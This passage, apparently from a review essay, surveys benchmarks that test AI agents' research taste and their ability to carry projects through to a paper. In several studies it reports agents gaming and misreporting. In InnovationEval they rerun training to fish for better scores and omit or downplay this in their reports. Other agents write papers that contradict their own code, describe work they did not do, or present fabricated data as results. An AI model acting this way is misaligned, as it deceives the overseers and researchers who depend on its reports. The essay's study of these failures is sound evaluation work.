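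Both auditors and judges also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and a judge's first choice went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way less often than a random pick would have. A laboratory that used such a judge to filter its agents' ideas would tend to discard the unusual ones. Non-obvious experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, so the auditors' verdicts on the results give no reason to avoid them. The judges may still be right that unusual experiments are worse, and the reviewers did recommend a larger study more often for Fable's and Opus's experiments than for Astra's and Sol's. Settling this would require human researchers to rate the same experiments, which none have done.

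### Designing a study and choosing its question

People did some of the judging in SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's test of political science proposals. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics that paired an important question with a credible design. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples of good taste. Each model tried 15 times, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

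Graders then saw a model's proposal beside a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would more convincingly answer its own question, and which proposal would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

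On design, the graders preferred GPT-4's proposal to Snyder's 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. Nearly all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident separates otherwise similar groups, as when a candidate barely wins in one district and barely loses in another. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate on design as 93%.

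The choice of question improved much less. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some much weaker models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was not.

One reason a model can be good at designing studies but bad at choosing questions is that it can learn the standards for design from textbooks. A reader can check whether a comparison isolates a cause without knowing whether the answer matters, but judging the question requires knowing what political scientists already believe and what would change their minds. The two aims can also conflict. Clean natural experiments are rare, so a model that starts by looking for one may end up with whatever narrow question that experiment can answer. Astra's designs were excellent and its questions were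 poor, as one would expect if it worked this way, but these results don't prove that it did.

Using Snyder's papers as the baseline probably widens the gap. Many of them are decades old, and researchers' methods have improved since then, so their designs may be easier to beat than a new paper's. Their questions are harder to beat, because Hall and Myers used papers that had become highly cited, and each model's ordinary attempts had to compete with questions already known to appeal to researchers. A fairer test would use questions that Snyder hasn't published yet, and Hall and Myers say they would love to run one.

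A more basic problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be a meaningful target, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the blind grading, since authorship could sway the graders only if they guessed it. The first can't fully explain the results either. If every grader had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time, and several clearly did worse than that. Some graders must have shared a preference, though they could have been the AI graders.

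### Comparing proposals with later papers

Comparing models' proposals with what researchers in the same field did next makes disagreement among graders less of a problem, because nobody has to grade the questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents built on six models searched literature collected from these fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with the 11,566 papers that the four fields produced between January and August 2026.

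To compare them, a language model reduced each proposal and paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every human paper, software found the five most similar proposals, and another model judged whether any of them matched it on each part. The score is

$$\text{idea matching} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

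Here $H$ is the set of human papers, and $m_i(h)$ is 1 if any of the five proposals matches paper $h$ on part $i$ and 0 if none does. The weight $w_i$ depends on $p_i$, the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so a match counts for more on parts where human papers rarely match each other. In code generation, about 25% of papers share their problem with another paper, which gives a weight of about 2.0, and 4% share their approach, which gives about 4.6. A proposal that matches a paper's type, problem and motivation, but has a different approach and plan, earns about 28% of the credit for that paper. Most of the score therefore depends on the fourth research decision, how to go about the work, and less than a third depends on what to investigate and why.

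The 2026 papers match one another at only 11% to 14%, which is the human level in this test. The agents averaged 18% of that level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms. They reached 26% of the human level at citing the same literature as the human papers. Making a group of proposals up to 17 times larger raised the scores only slightly. A frontier model might do better, since none of the six models is among the strongest available and *rTaste* found large differences between weaker and stronger models.

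Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a field is working on much more easily than the concrete approaches it takes. Two of their analyses partly support this. In the first, they took 1,136 proposals that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in the field of automated research, and labelled each proposal and human paper with a task and a method. When the agents were assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, they covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method.

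The second analysis covered each part separately. The table shows the share of human-written papers in automated research that had a match on each part when the agents were assigned topics.

| Part | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

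Both models match problems more often than approaches, but so do people, because there are many ways to tackle one problem. DeepSeek's results fit the conclusion, at 18% of the human level on problems and 10% on approaches, but Llama's don't, at 28% on problems and 35% on approaches. Both models also miss most of the problems that people chose. Agents that cover the right broad topics may still be poor at finding a specific question within them, which is the second of the six decisions and the one they seemed likely to do well on in this test.

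A failed match is also not necessarily a mistake. One human paper dealt with models that are divided into many specialised parts and lose time loading the parts they need. It retrained the component that selects parts to favour recently used ones. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting from the prompt's topic which parts it would need, and loading them early. The benchmark correctly counts this as a different approach, but the comparison doesn't show which would work better.

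### Is a good question one that people went on to ask?

Other researchers make the same assumption as Zhong and colleagues. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) has models submit up to five ranked ideas and scores the ideas against later papers, in 624 rounds across 52 topics. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, start with high-quality papers and the few earlier works that probably inspired each one, so that models can begin from the same material as people did. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, give models the research question and train them to write proposals that later papers bear out.

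There is a good case for using published papers as ground truth. A paper usually takes months of work by people who know what their field lacks and what their laboratory can do. The topics of thousands of papers depend less on one person's taste than a panel's ratings do. New papers also appear every month, so the answer key can always be newer than the model's training data. Finally, an agent whose ideas never resemble what researchers do has probably misunderstood the field.

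A benchmark that judges research proposals by whether they match published papers can miss good questions. Suppose that in the year when the laboratory's model loses its ability to do arithmetic, everyone in the field is testing mixtures of training data. An agent proposes to find out what further training overwrites in a model. No paper published that year asks this, so the proposal earns no credit. Three years later somebody else asks it, and the answer lets laboratories prevent the damage. Waiting longer for a matching paper would help only if somebody eventually took up the question, and by then newer models would have been trained on the answer.

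Suppose that 40 laboratories publish new mixtures that year, all tested on the same 1,000 sums. Researchers later discover that the improved models had memorised those sums and were no better at any others. An agent that proposed one more mixture could have matched all 40 papers. Because the formula gives every human paper equal weight, those 40 papers together would count 40 times as much as a single paper that opened a lasting line of work.

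Even when researchers choose the right questions, a perfect forecaster would propose only what they were about to do anyway. That could save a laboratory some months. But a research leader is most useful when she sees something that others would have missed, and scoring proposals by their agreement with later work gives no credit for that.

Zhong and colleagues accept much of this. They use "research taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community actually makes, and say that high matching does not by itself imply high quality. To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers on a scale of 0 to 100, without being told the source. (The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the blinding was far from complete.)

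| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a human paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals with no match | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Human papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Human papers with no match | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasise the second column, where unmatched proposals do worst, and infer that these are weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. That seems right for the average proposal. But the first column shows that matching hardly affected the overall rating, and among human papers the unmatched ones were, if anything, expected to succeed more often. A sample of 48 unmatched proposals is also too small to show whether one in a thousand is an important neglected question. Reviewers might not recognise such a question, since questions are often neglected because experts underrate them.

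The comparison between models counts more heavily against the premise. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas from later human work, but experts gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores and received the highest rating, 46.9. Six models are too few to establish a general rule.

Agreement is therefore reasonable evidence that a model knows what a field is working on, but not that it could improve on the field's choices. Wang, Jiang and colleagues use agreement as a training target, which is riskier than using it as a test because the reward encourages the model to stay with what the field would already choose.

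### Agents that ask the same question

Agents already propose similar experiments without such training. One of the seven papers in *rTaste* presented a faster way for a model to generate text, with an argument in the appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models, working alone and in teams, made eight separate attempts, each proposing five experiments. All eight listed the same check of that argument first.

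In *rTaste*, 44% of the proposals appeared on at least one of the lists of obvious follow-ups. The share fell from 61% of first proposals to 35% of fifth proposals. Asking for more ideas and looking at the later ones would be an easy remedy, although a model that then ranked the ideas would tend to move the early ones back to the top. Working as a team made little difference. The teams' critics and leaders improved the design of the experiments more than the choice of question.

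Obvious experiments are often worth running. Kanke notes that agents can check a new paper's claims for a few dollars each, and five proposals by one agent cost about $15 to write and run. People also duplicate one another's work. Without lists written by people for the same seven papers, nobody can tell whether 44% is unusually high.

*IdeaTaste* does compare agents with people, and the agents' proposals resemble one another far more than the human papers do. One measure is the share of a document's idea, weighted as before, that no similar document in the same group repeats. This share was 88% for the human papers on automated research and 23% for 300 proposals by DeepSeek agents that had received only a description of the field. The human group was almost four times as large, which gave each paper more chances to resemble another, so the real difference is probably greater.

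Studies of completed work support the same conclusion. In a working paper on autonomous research agents, Zampa (2026) finds that agents do better in areas with a dense existing literature, and finds no comparable pattern among human papers. That would give an agent, or a laboratory judging it by results, a reason to stay in crowded areas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than people's, and they still needed human guidance.

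Fairly simple guidance can make agents' proposals much more varied. When DeepSeek's agents chose their own subjects in automated research, their 1,136 proposals covered 36 different tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. Showing the agents a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers on each, raised the number only to 39. Assigning each agent a topic raised it to 125, and also letting the agents read one another's earlier proposals raised it to 192. But the benchmark's software, rather than the agents, supplied those topics, in proportion to how often people had already written about them.

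## Carrying an open question through to a paper

Most of a project's decisions come after someone has found a promising question. In *rTaste*, the agent that proposed an experiment never had to act on the result, because other agents ran it. Suppose the researcher in the arithmetic example investigates what further training overwrites in a model, and her first experiment shows nothing. Her idea may be wrong, or the test may have been too small to detect the effect. If a larger test also shows nothing, she can design a different one, try another idea or go back to mixing data. If she finds something, she has to judge whether it would convince a sceptic, because nobody gave her a score to reach.

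On shorter tasks, a metric and a deadline settle most of these decisions in advance. Several groups have therefore given agents whole projects that end in a paper or a new method. Some groups supply the question, while others supply little more than a topic.

### Shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues introduced what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent can't have seen the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

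They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper's question was whether researchers can split a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

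The instructions settled the first two of the six research decisions and part of the third. The agent working on personas had to deliver a method, evidence about whether the traits were independent, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained the model for. It still had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and how much evidence would be enough.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for chips, and web access. They were given five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents could send their drafts to another agent that saw only the paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

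The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded, far too broadly, that no internal signal could. Nguyen agreed from experience that those particular signals don't work, so the experimental results were probably correct.

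Africa thought the agent had picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand and measured them badly. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many of that trait's typical words the model used, so a model could score as more cheerful just by learning cheerful words.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and the only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, 11 collaborators answered a question about likely failures, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Africa and Nguyen found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents could also run the experiments they chose, but they used the results poorly.

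### Failures of direction and of execution

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The table matches each one to the research decision it mainly affected.

| Failure | What the agents did | Decision it mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes publishable research | Drew conclusions from small, handmade or synthetic data | What counts as an answer |
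| Uncreative responses to problems | Added caveats instead of redesigning experiments | Which approach or experiment comes next |
| Poor backtracking | Stayed with a weak approach for days | When to stop or change course |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished with more than half their model credits unspent | When to stop or change course |
| Instruction drift | Exceeded the page limit and ignored other rules | How to implement |

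The agents' clearest failures in setting direction are judging the standard poorly and backtracking poorly. They changed course too quickly at first and too slowly afterwards. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the week on a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build was impossible. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours because the early results looked good.

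Bad experiments caused some of these bad decisions. Each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, on too little data, so it tended to discard its best ideas and keep a weaker one. With larger tests, the same agent might have kept a better idea.

The uncreative responses are harder to classify, because a better response might have been a stronger experiment, which takes experimental taste, or a new framing of the question, which is direction-setting. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them. The second agent never recommended accepting either paper, and its reviews contained many of the objections Africa and Nguyen made later. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

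Both agents seem to have made a bad decision to stop, since they finished with credits unspent while the reviews were still negative. A simpler problem may also have contributed, which is that they couldn't judge how much they could do with a given amount of time or money. Instruction drift is mostly a failure of execution. Both papers exceeded the nine pages NeurIPS allows, which would have disqualified them before review. But the agents also ignored rules about how long to explore before committing to an approach, so forgetting instructions probably affected their early choices.

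By this classification, the agents went wrong mostly in the decisions they made between having a first hypothesis and writing the paper. That makes shadow evaluations some of the most direct evidence about direction-setting, but the classification is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or were locked into their early beliefs. The rules also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. In a laboratory, the TabPFN agent could have told a supervisor after 14 hours that six ideas hadn't worked.

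The sample is tiny: two papers and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarks in passing that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a space of traits that could guide future training. The agent's instructions hadn't mentioned that purpose, but Africa's criticism of the word counts would apply regardless. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

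To test whether the scaffold had caused the failures, they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent also produced nothing original and ran experiments that were too small, although it did find a real dataset to test its alarm on. It misjudged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper. The failures are therefore not limited to one model or scaffold, but both models are from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. People chose the research question, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether an agent could choose one.

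### Rediscovering a training method

In October, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group, tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* whether agents could invent something as useful as a recently published method. They call the test InnovationEval. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a language model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

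Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with SDPO's:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{SDPO}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score of a model trained with each method. If the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 47 would have achieved 35% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, apparently by adapting older methods it already knew. But its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, and excluded the part of Sol's improvement that came from breaking the spirit of the task, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

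Both agents tried to inflate their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method scores 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will average about 41.5. Fable 5 described its extra runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol didn't mention its extra runs in its report. The transcripts show that both agents understood that the reruns would inflate their scores.

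Owen and Bye's control experiment shows that the 15% is not a measure of how good the agents' ideas were. They gave the same task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper and which showed signs of having memorised it. In a separate run, they gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched SDPO, even though they didn't need to invent anything.

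Execution was therefore a bottleneck too. An agent that had thought of SDPO itself would probably also have fallen short of the full gain. The control doesn't show that ideas were unimportant, since Astra got the highest score by building on part of SDPO. But Astra is also a newer model than Sol, so its lead can't be attributed to knowing the method.

Fable 5.1's attempt shows how mistakes in execution can lead to a poor choice of direction, because a researcher can't judge ideas well from unreliable experiments. The agent started to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up on the method. SDPO works, so the fault was probably in the implementation or the experiments, but the agent's own results gave it reason to change course.

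InnovationEval has so far used only one published method, which is a demanding one. Papers mostly report ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many researchers have spent 3,000 chip hours on ideas that failed. A score of 15% means that an agent did much worse than one successful project, but the typical project may also do worse than that one. Fable 5's result is harder still to interpret, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

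### Problems whose authors set the standard

An open question has no published result to compare an agent's work with, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had scientists define success in advance. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, each took one or more of their own papers, proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published, and listed the conditions it would have to meet. The resulting 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

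The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of conditions. In some problems it has to find a better method, but about half are exploratory. In one of these, it has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless. There is no single number to improve, so the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question. It has no time limit. When the agent ends its session, the system restarts it, up to five times, until the agent judges its work complete.

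A valid submission has to be honest, be complete and meet the scientist's standard for quality. None of the nine agents' 135 submissions were valid, and 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or described work the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. Only one submission, by Astra, was complete.

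The score of zero out of 135 understates the agents' performance, because a single missed item made a submission invalid. Astra satisfied 98% of the items on honesty and 84% of the items specific to each problem. Four of its 15 papers would have met the standard's requirement for scientific success if 90% of those items had been enough. In 128 submissions, the agent did not supply adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Lee and colleagues found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, so the other 52 had no recorded failure of that kind.

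Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was finished. Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check whether anything was missing. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete. In 34 of the logs, the agent noticed that it hadn't met a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something easier.

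These results support what Kirgis and colleagues found about backtracking and stopping, and they come from many more projects and newer models. They provide less evidence about setting a direction, because the scientists had chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. The benchmark even penalises some changes of direction, since it counts narrowing the question as a failure to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge, though, that narrowing a question can be reasonable in research.

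The lack of a human baseline is a more serious limitation. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so nobody knows whether a scientist with the same resources could satisfy every item. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the highest-scoring agent, so its lead is less certain than the finding that all the agents fell short.

### Letting the agent choose its own question

Some systems receive a topic and choose the question themselves. The best known is The AI Scientist, two versions of which served as scaffolds in *FML-bench*. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the system builds up a list of ideas within a field that people specify and discards those that resemble published work. It then runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

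With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on deep-learning methods that had failed to work as hoped. Reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received an average score of 6.33. The organisers would probably have accepted it if Lu and colleagues hadn't withdrawn it, as they had planned. The other two fell short of that level. Lu and colleagues thought none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference.

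This was the first time that a paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review, but the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three papers each have a 70% chance, at least one will be accepted 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues had also picked the most promising work at each stage. They point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but along with many others and at greater cost. Still, choosing which ideas deserve more work is a large part of research taste, and people did some of that choosing in this experiment.

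*MLR-Bench* and ResearchArena also start from topics and test several models under the same conditions. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the descriptions of 201 machine-learning workshops. It scores ideas, proposals, experiments and writing separately, as well as complete papers. In ResearchArena, described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents each wrote three papers per topic on 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 117 papers.

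The instructions given to a system, even just a topic, can strongly influence what kind of research question it chooses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that wrote five papers without any research advice from people. The kind of research it did depended on the one or two sentences that set its area and, within an area, on the procedure it followed to form a question. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline assessments for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low.

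### What reviewers can judge

Peer review usefully judges the whole paper, including the choice of question, by a single standard, which human researchers also have to meet. But its decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, and even weaker evidence that the system that wrote it could produce another good one.

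Unreported failures make an acceptance even less informative. The 117 papers in ResearchArena cost about $9 each to generate. At that price, a company could generate 100 papers for about $900 and submit them all. If each had only a 2% chance of acceptance, the company would have an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted, which it could announce without mentioning the rejections. Lu and colleagues did report all three of their submissions. In a survey of 24 autonomous research systems, Ding and colleagues found that the number of attempts and the method of selecting among them were disclosed for 67%. Readers can't work out a success rate for the remaining third.

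Model reviewers are cheap enough to assess every paper, so researchers aren't tempted to report only the best. Lu and colleagues built one that predicted conference decisions about as well as people did. On papers published after the model's training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for the human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. But the two made opposite kinds of error. Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers. At the published error rates, the model would accept 25 of those 30 and 36 of the 70 that the conference rejected. Human reviewers would accept only about 14 of the 30 and 12 of the 70. When most papers are weak, as agents' papers still tend to be, a reviewer that accepts half of the weak ones will greatly overestimate how many are good.

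ResearchArena shows how much a paper's review depends on what the reviewer can see. Zhang and colleagues first used a Stanford tool that reads only the manuscript and scores it from 0 to 10. They then had the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs, and checked the files themselves.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with too few experiments |
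|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers did as well as the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. This is weak evidence of quality, because the scoring tool rated accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. Every agent's average fell once reviewers could see the files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

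Invented results were even more common in *MLR-Bench*, which used older models. In eight of ten projects, the coding agent reported results based on made-up or placeholder data, usually after its code had failed to run. It did this even when told not to. The model judge, which could read the code, caught more of these cases than the human reviewers, who mostly worked from the paper. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. That supports using the judge in place of a typical reviewer, but human reviewers often disagree, so the standard is easy to meet.

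Fabrication has become rarer in the best agents. Codex's papers in ResearchArena rarely contradicted their files, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to deceive the reviewers. But honest papers can still be weak. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, about half as many as Claude Code, and often called the result a pilot study. Both kinds of model review credited candour about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. An agent aiming for a good review could therefore learn to ask small questions and report its limited results frankly.

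### A poor idea or poor execution

When an agent chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes a weak paper, the paper doesn't show which step went wrong. Lee and colleagues make this point about systems like The AI Scientist, and it is the reason they supply the direction themselves. In a simple model, an agent succeeds when it has a good idea and also carries it out well:

$$P(\text{good paper}) = P(\text{good idea}) \times P(\text{good execution} \mid \text{good idea})$$

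The percentage of an agent's papers that are good isn't enough to determine how well it chooses ideas or how well it carries them out. If 9% of its papers are good, perhaps 90% of its ideas are good and it carries out only 10% of those well, or perhaps only 10% of its ideas are good and it carries out 90% of those well. Both figures could also be 30%. A laboratory might let the first agent choose projects for human engineers, but give the second one questions that people had chosen.

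A paper that scores well is more informative than one that scores poorly, because a good result usually requires both choosing a good question and investigating it well. That holds only if the results are real, nobody has hidden the failures, and people haven't chosen the question for the AI.

One possible solution is to score each stage separately, as *MLR-Bench* does. Model judges gave the ideas of six models average overall scores between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10. Complete papers averaged between 3.8 and 4.7, and soundness was their weakest point. This gap may reflect lenient judging of ideas rather than good ideas poorly executed, because an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the other five, still got 7.7 for its ideas. The judges also scored the ideas before any experiments were run, and judgments of that kind misled the expert reviewers in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study.

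ResearchArena leaves the question open for a different reason. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the papers by hand, they chose to check integrity rather than novelty, because they could compare a reported number with a file, whereas opinions on novelty are subjective. They named experimental rigour as the main bottleneck. The files support their claim that rigour was poor, but a check designed to find faults in execution can't establish that the ideas were better. The agents' own reviews rated Claude Code's papers highest for novelty and significance and Codex's highest for reliability, so which agent looks like the better researcher depends on whether novelty and significance matter more than reliability.

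More computing power doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's projects on eight topics with eight much faster chips, and Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that Codex's experimental design was holding it back. But a poor choice of question would have produced the same result, because faster chips wouldn't make the question more interesting.

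The studies that hold part of a project fixed are more informative. *Into the Unknown* gives agents good directions and they still fail, so many of the papers in ResearchArena would probably have been weak even with better questions. InnovationEval goes further and supplies the method itself in its control. Both show that agents fall short in execution, but neither shows how good an agent's own questions are, because poor execution can lead to a weak paper whether or not the question was good.

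The two parts of the simple model are also not independent. An agent that runs experiments badly gets misleading results and drops good ideas, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO. As agents get better at engineering, they may therefore seem to get better at choosing directions, even if they are no better at recognising a good question. To separate judgment from engineering, an experimenter would have to give different agents' ideas to the same competent executor, much as *rTaste* did with its small experiments, and follow the ideas long enough to see which were worth the effort.

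## Whether execution scores can stand in for direction-setting

Finding out which of an agent's ideas were worth pursuing takes months, but execution scores already exist for every leading model. If they also indicated how well an agent sets a direction, a laboratory could skip the slow test. People defend this shortcut by arguing that a general ability underlies both skills, that experiments cost little, or that direction-setting can be divided into small tasks.

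### One ability behind both skills

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, which suggests that the tests partly measure a general ability. Choosing what to investigate plausibly draws on that ability too, since the choice requires knowledge of a field and careful reasoning about what a result would imply. If both claims are true, a laboratory can estimate a model's skill at direction-setting from its other scores.

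The claim about a general ability has good support, and it seems to cover experimental taste. The compute multiplier in *TasteVal* closely follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without any lab training models for it. The tasks with a hidden metric also support the claim. Opus 5.0's multiplier was eight times Opus 4.5's when both models were given the metric, and more than nine times when neither was. This suggests that the newer model improved about as much at working without a given measure of success as with one, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

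However, the relation between general ability and taste has changed over time. Until GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A ten-point gain would have multiplied taste by about 1.6 at the old rate and by 4.5 at the new one, so a forecaster who used the old rate would have badly underestimated today's models. One can still argue that the index is good enough for choosing between models, since that only requires the ranking to hold, and in *TasteVal* stronger models did generally have more taste.

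It is harder to show that choosing questions draws on the same ability. On SnyderBench, GPT-6.2 Astra designed excellent studies but chose worse questions than some much weaker models, and in the November rerun of TASTE, newer models still judged proposals no better than chance. The best reply is that both tests are noisy, and noise hides correlations. In classical test theory,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

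where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two tests' reliabilities, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the true correlation between execution and choosing questions is 0.8, the execution test has a reliability of 0.9, and the test of questions has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation would be about 0.42, so a strong link would look like a modest one. But two perfectly reliable tests of abilities with a true correlation of 0.42 would give the same result. Noise explains why a link might not show up in the data, but it isn't evidence that the link exists.

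Even if execution scores and direction-setting correlate strongly across several generations of models, the correlation might be of little use for comparing models released in the same month. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't help anyone decide which of two ten-year-olds reads better. In *rTaste*, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra on sound, valuable and new experiments but proposed far fewer that weren't obvious.

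The gap between execution and direction-setting may also widen, because laboratories can train models on any task that a program can score, which favours execution. So far, experimental taste has kept improving despite such training, but there is too little evidence to tell whether models have also become better at choosing questions. A high execution score is therefore a good reason to test whether a model chooses good questions, though the score alone is weak evidence that it does.

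### Trying everything

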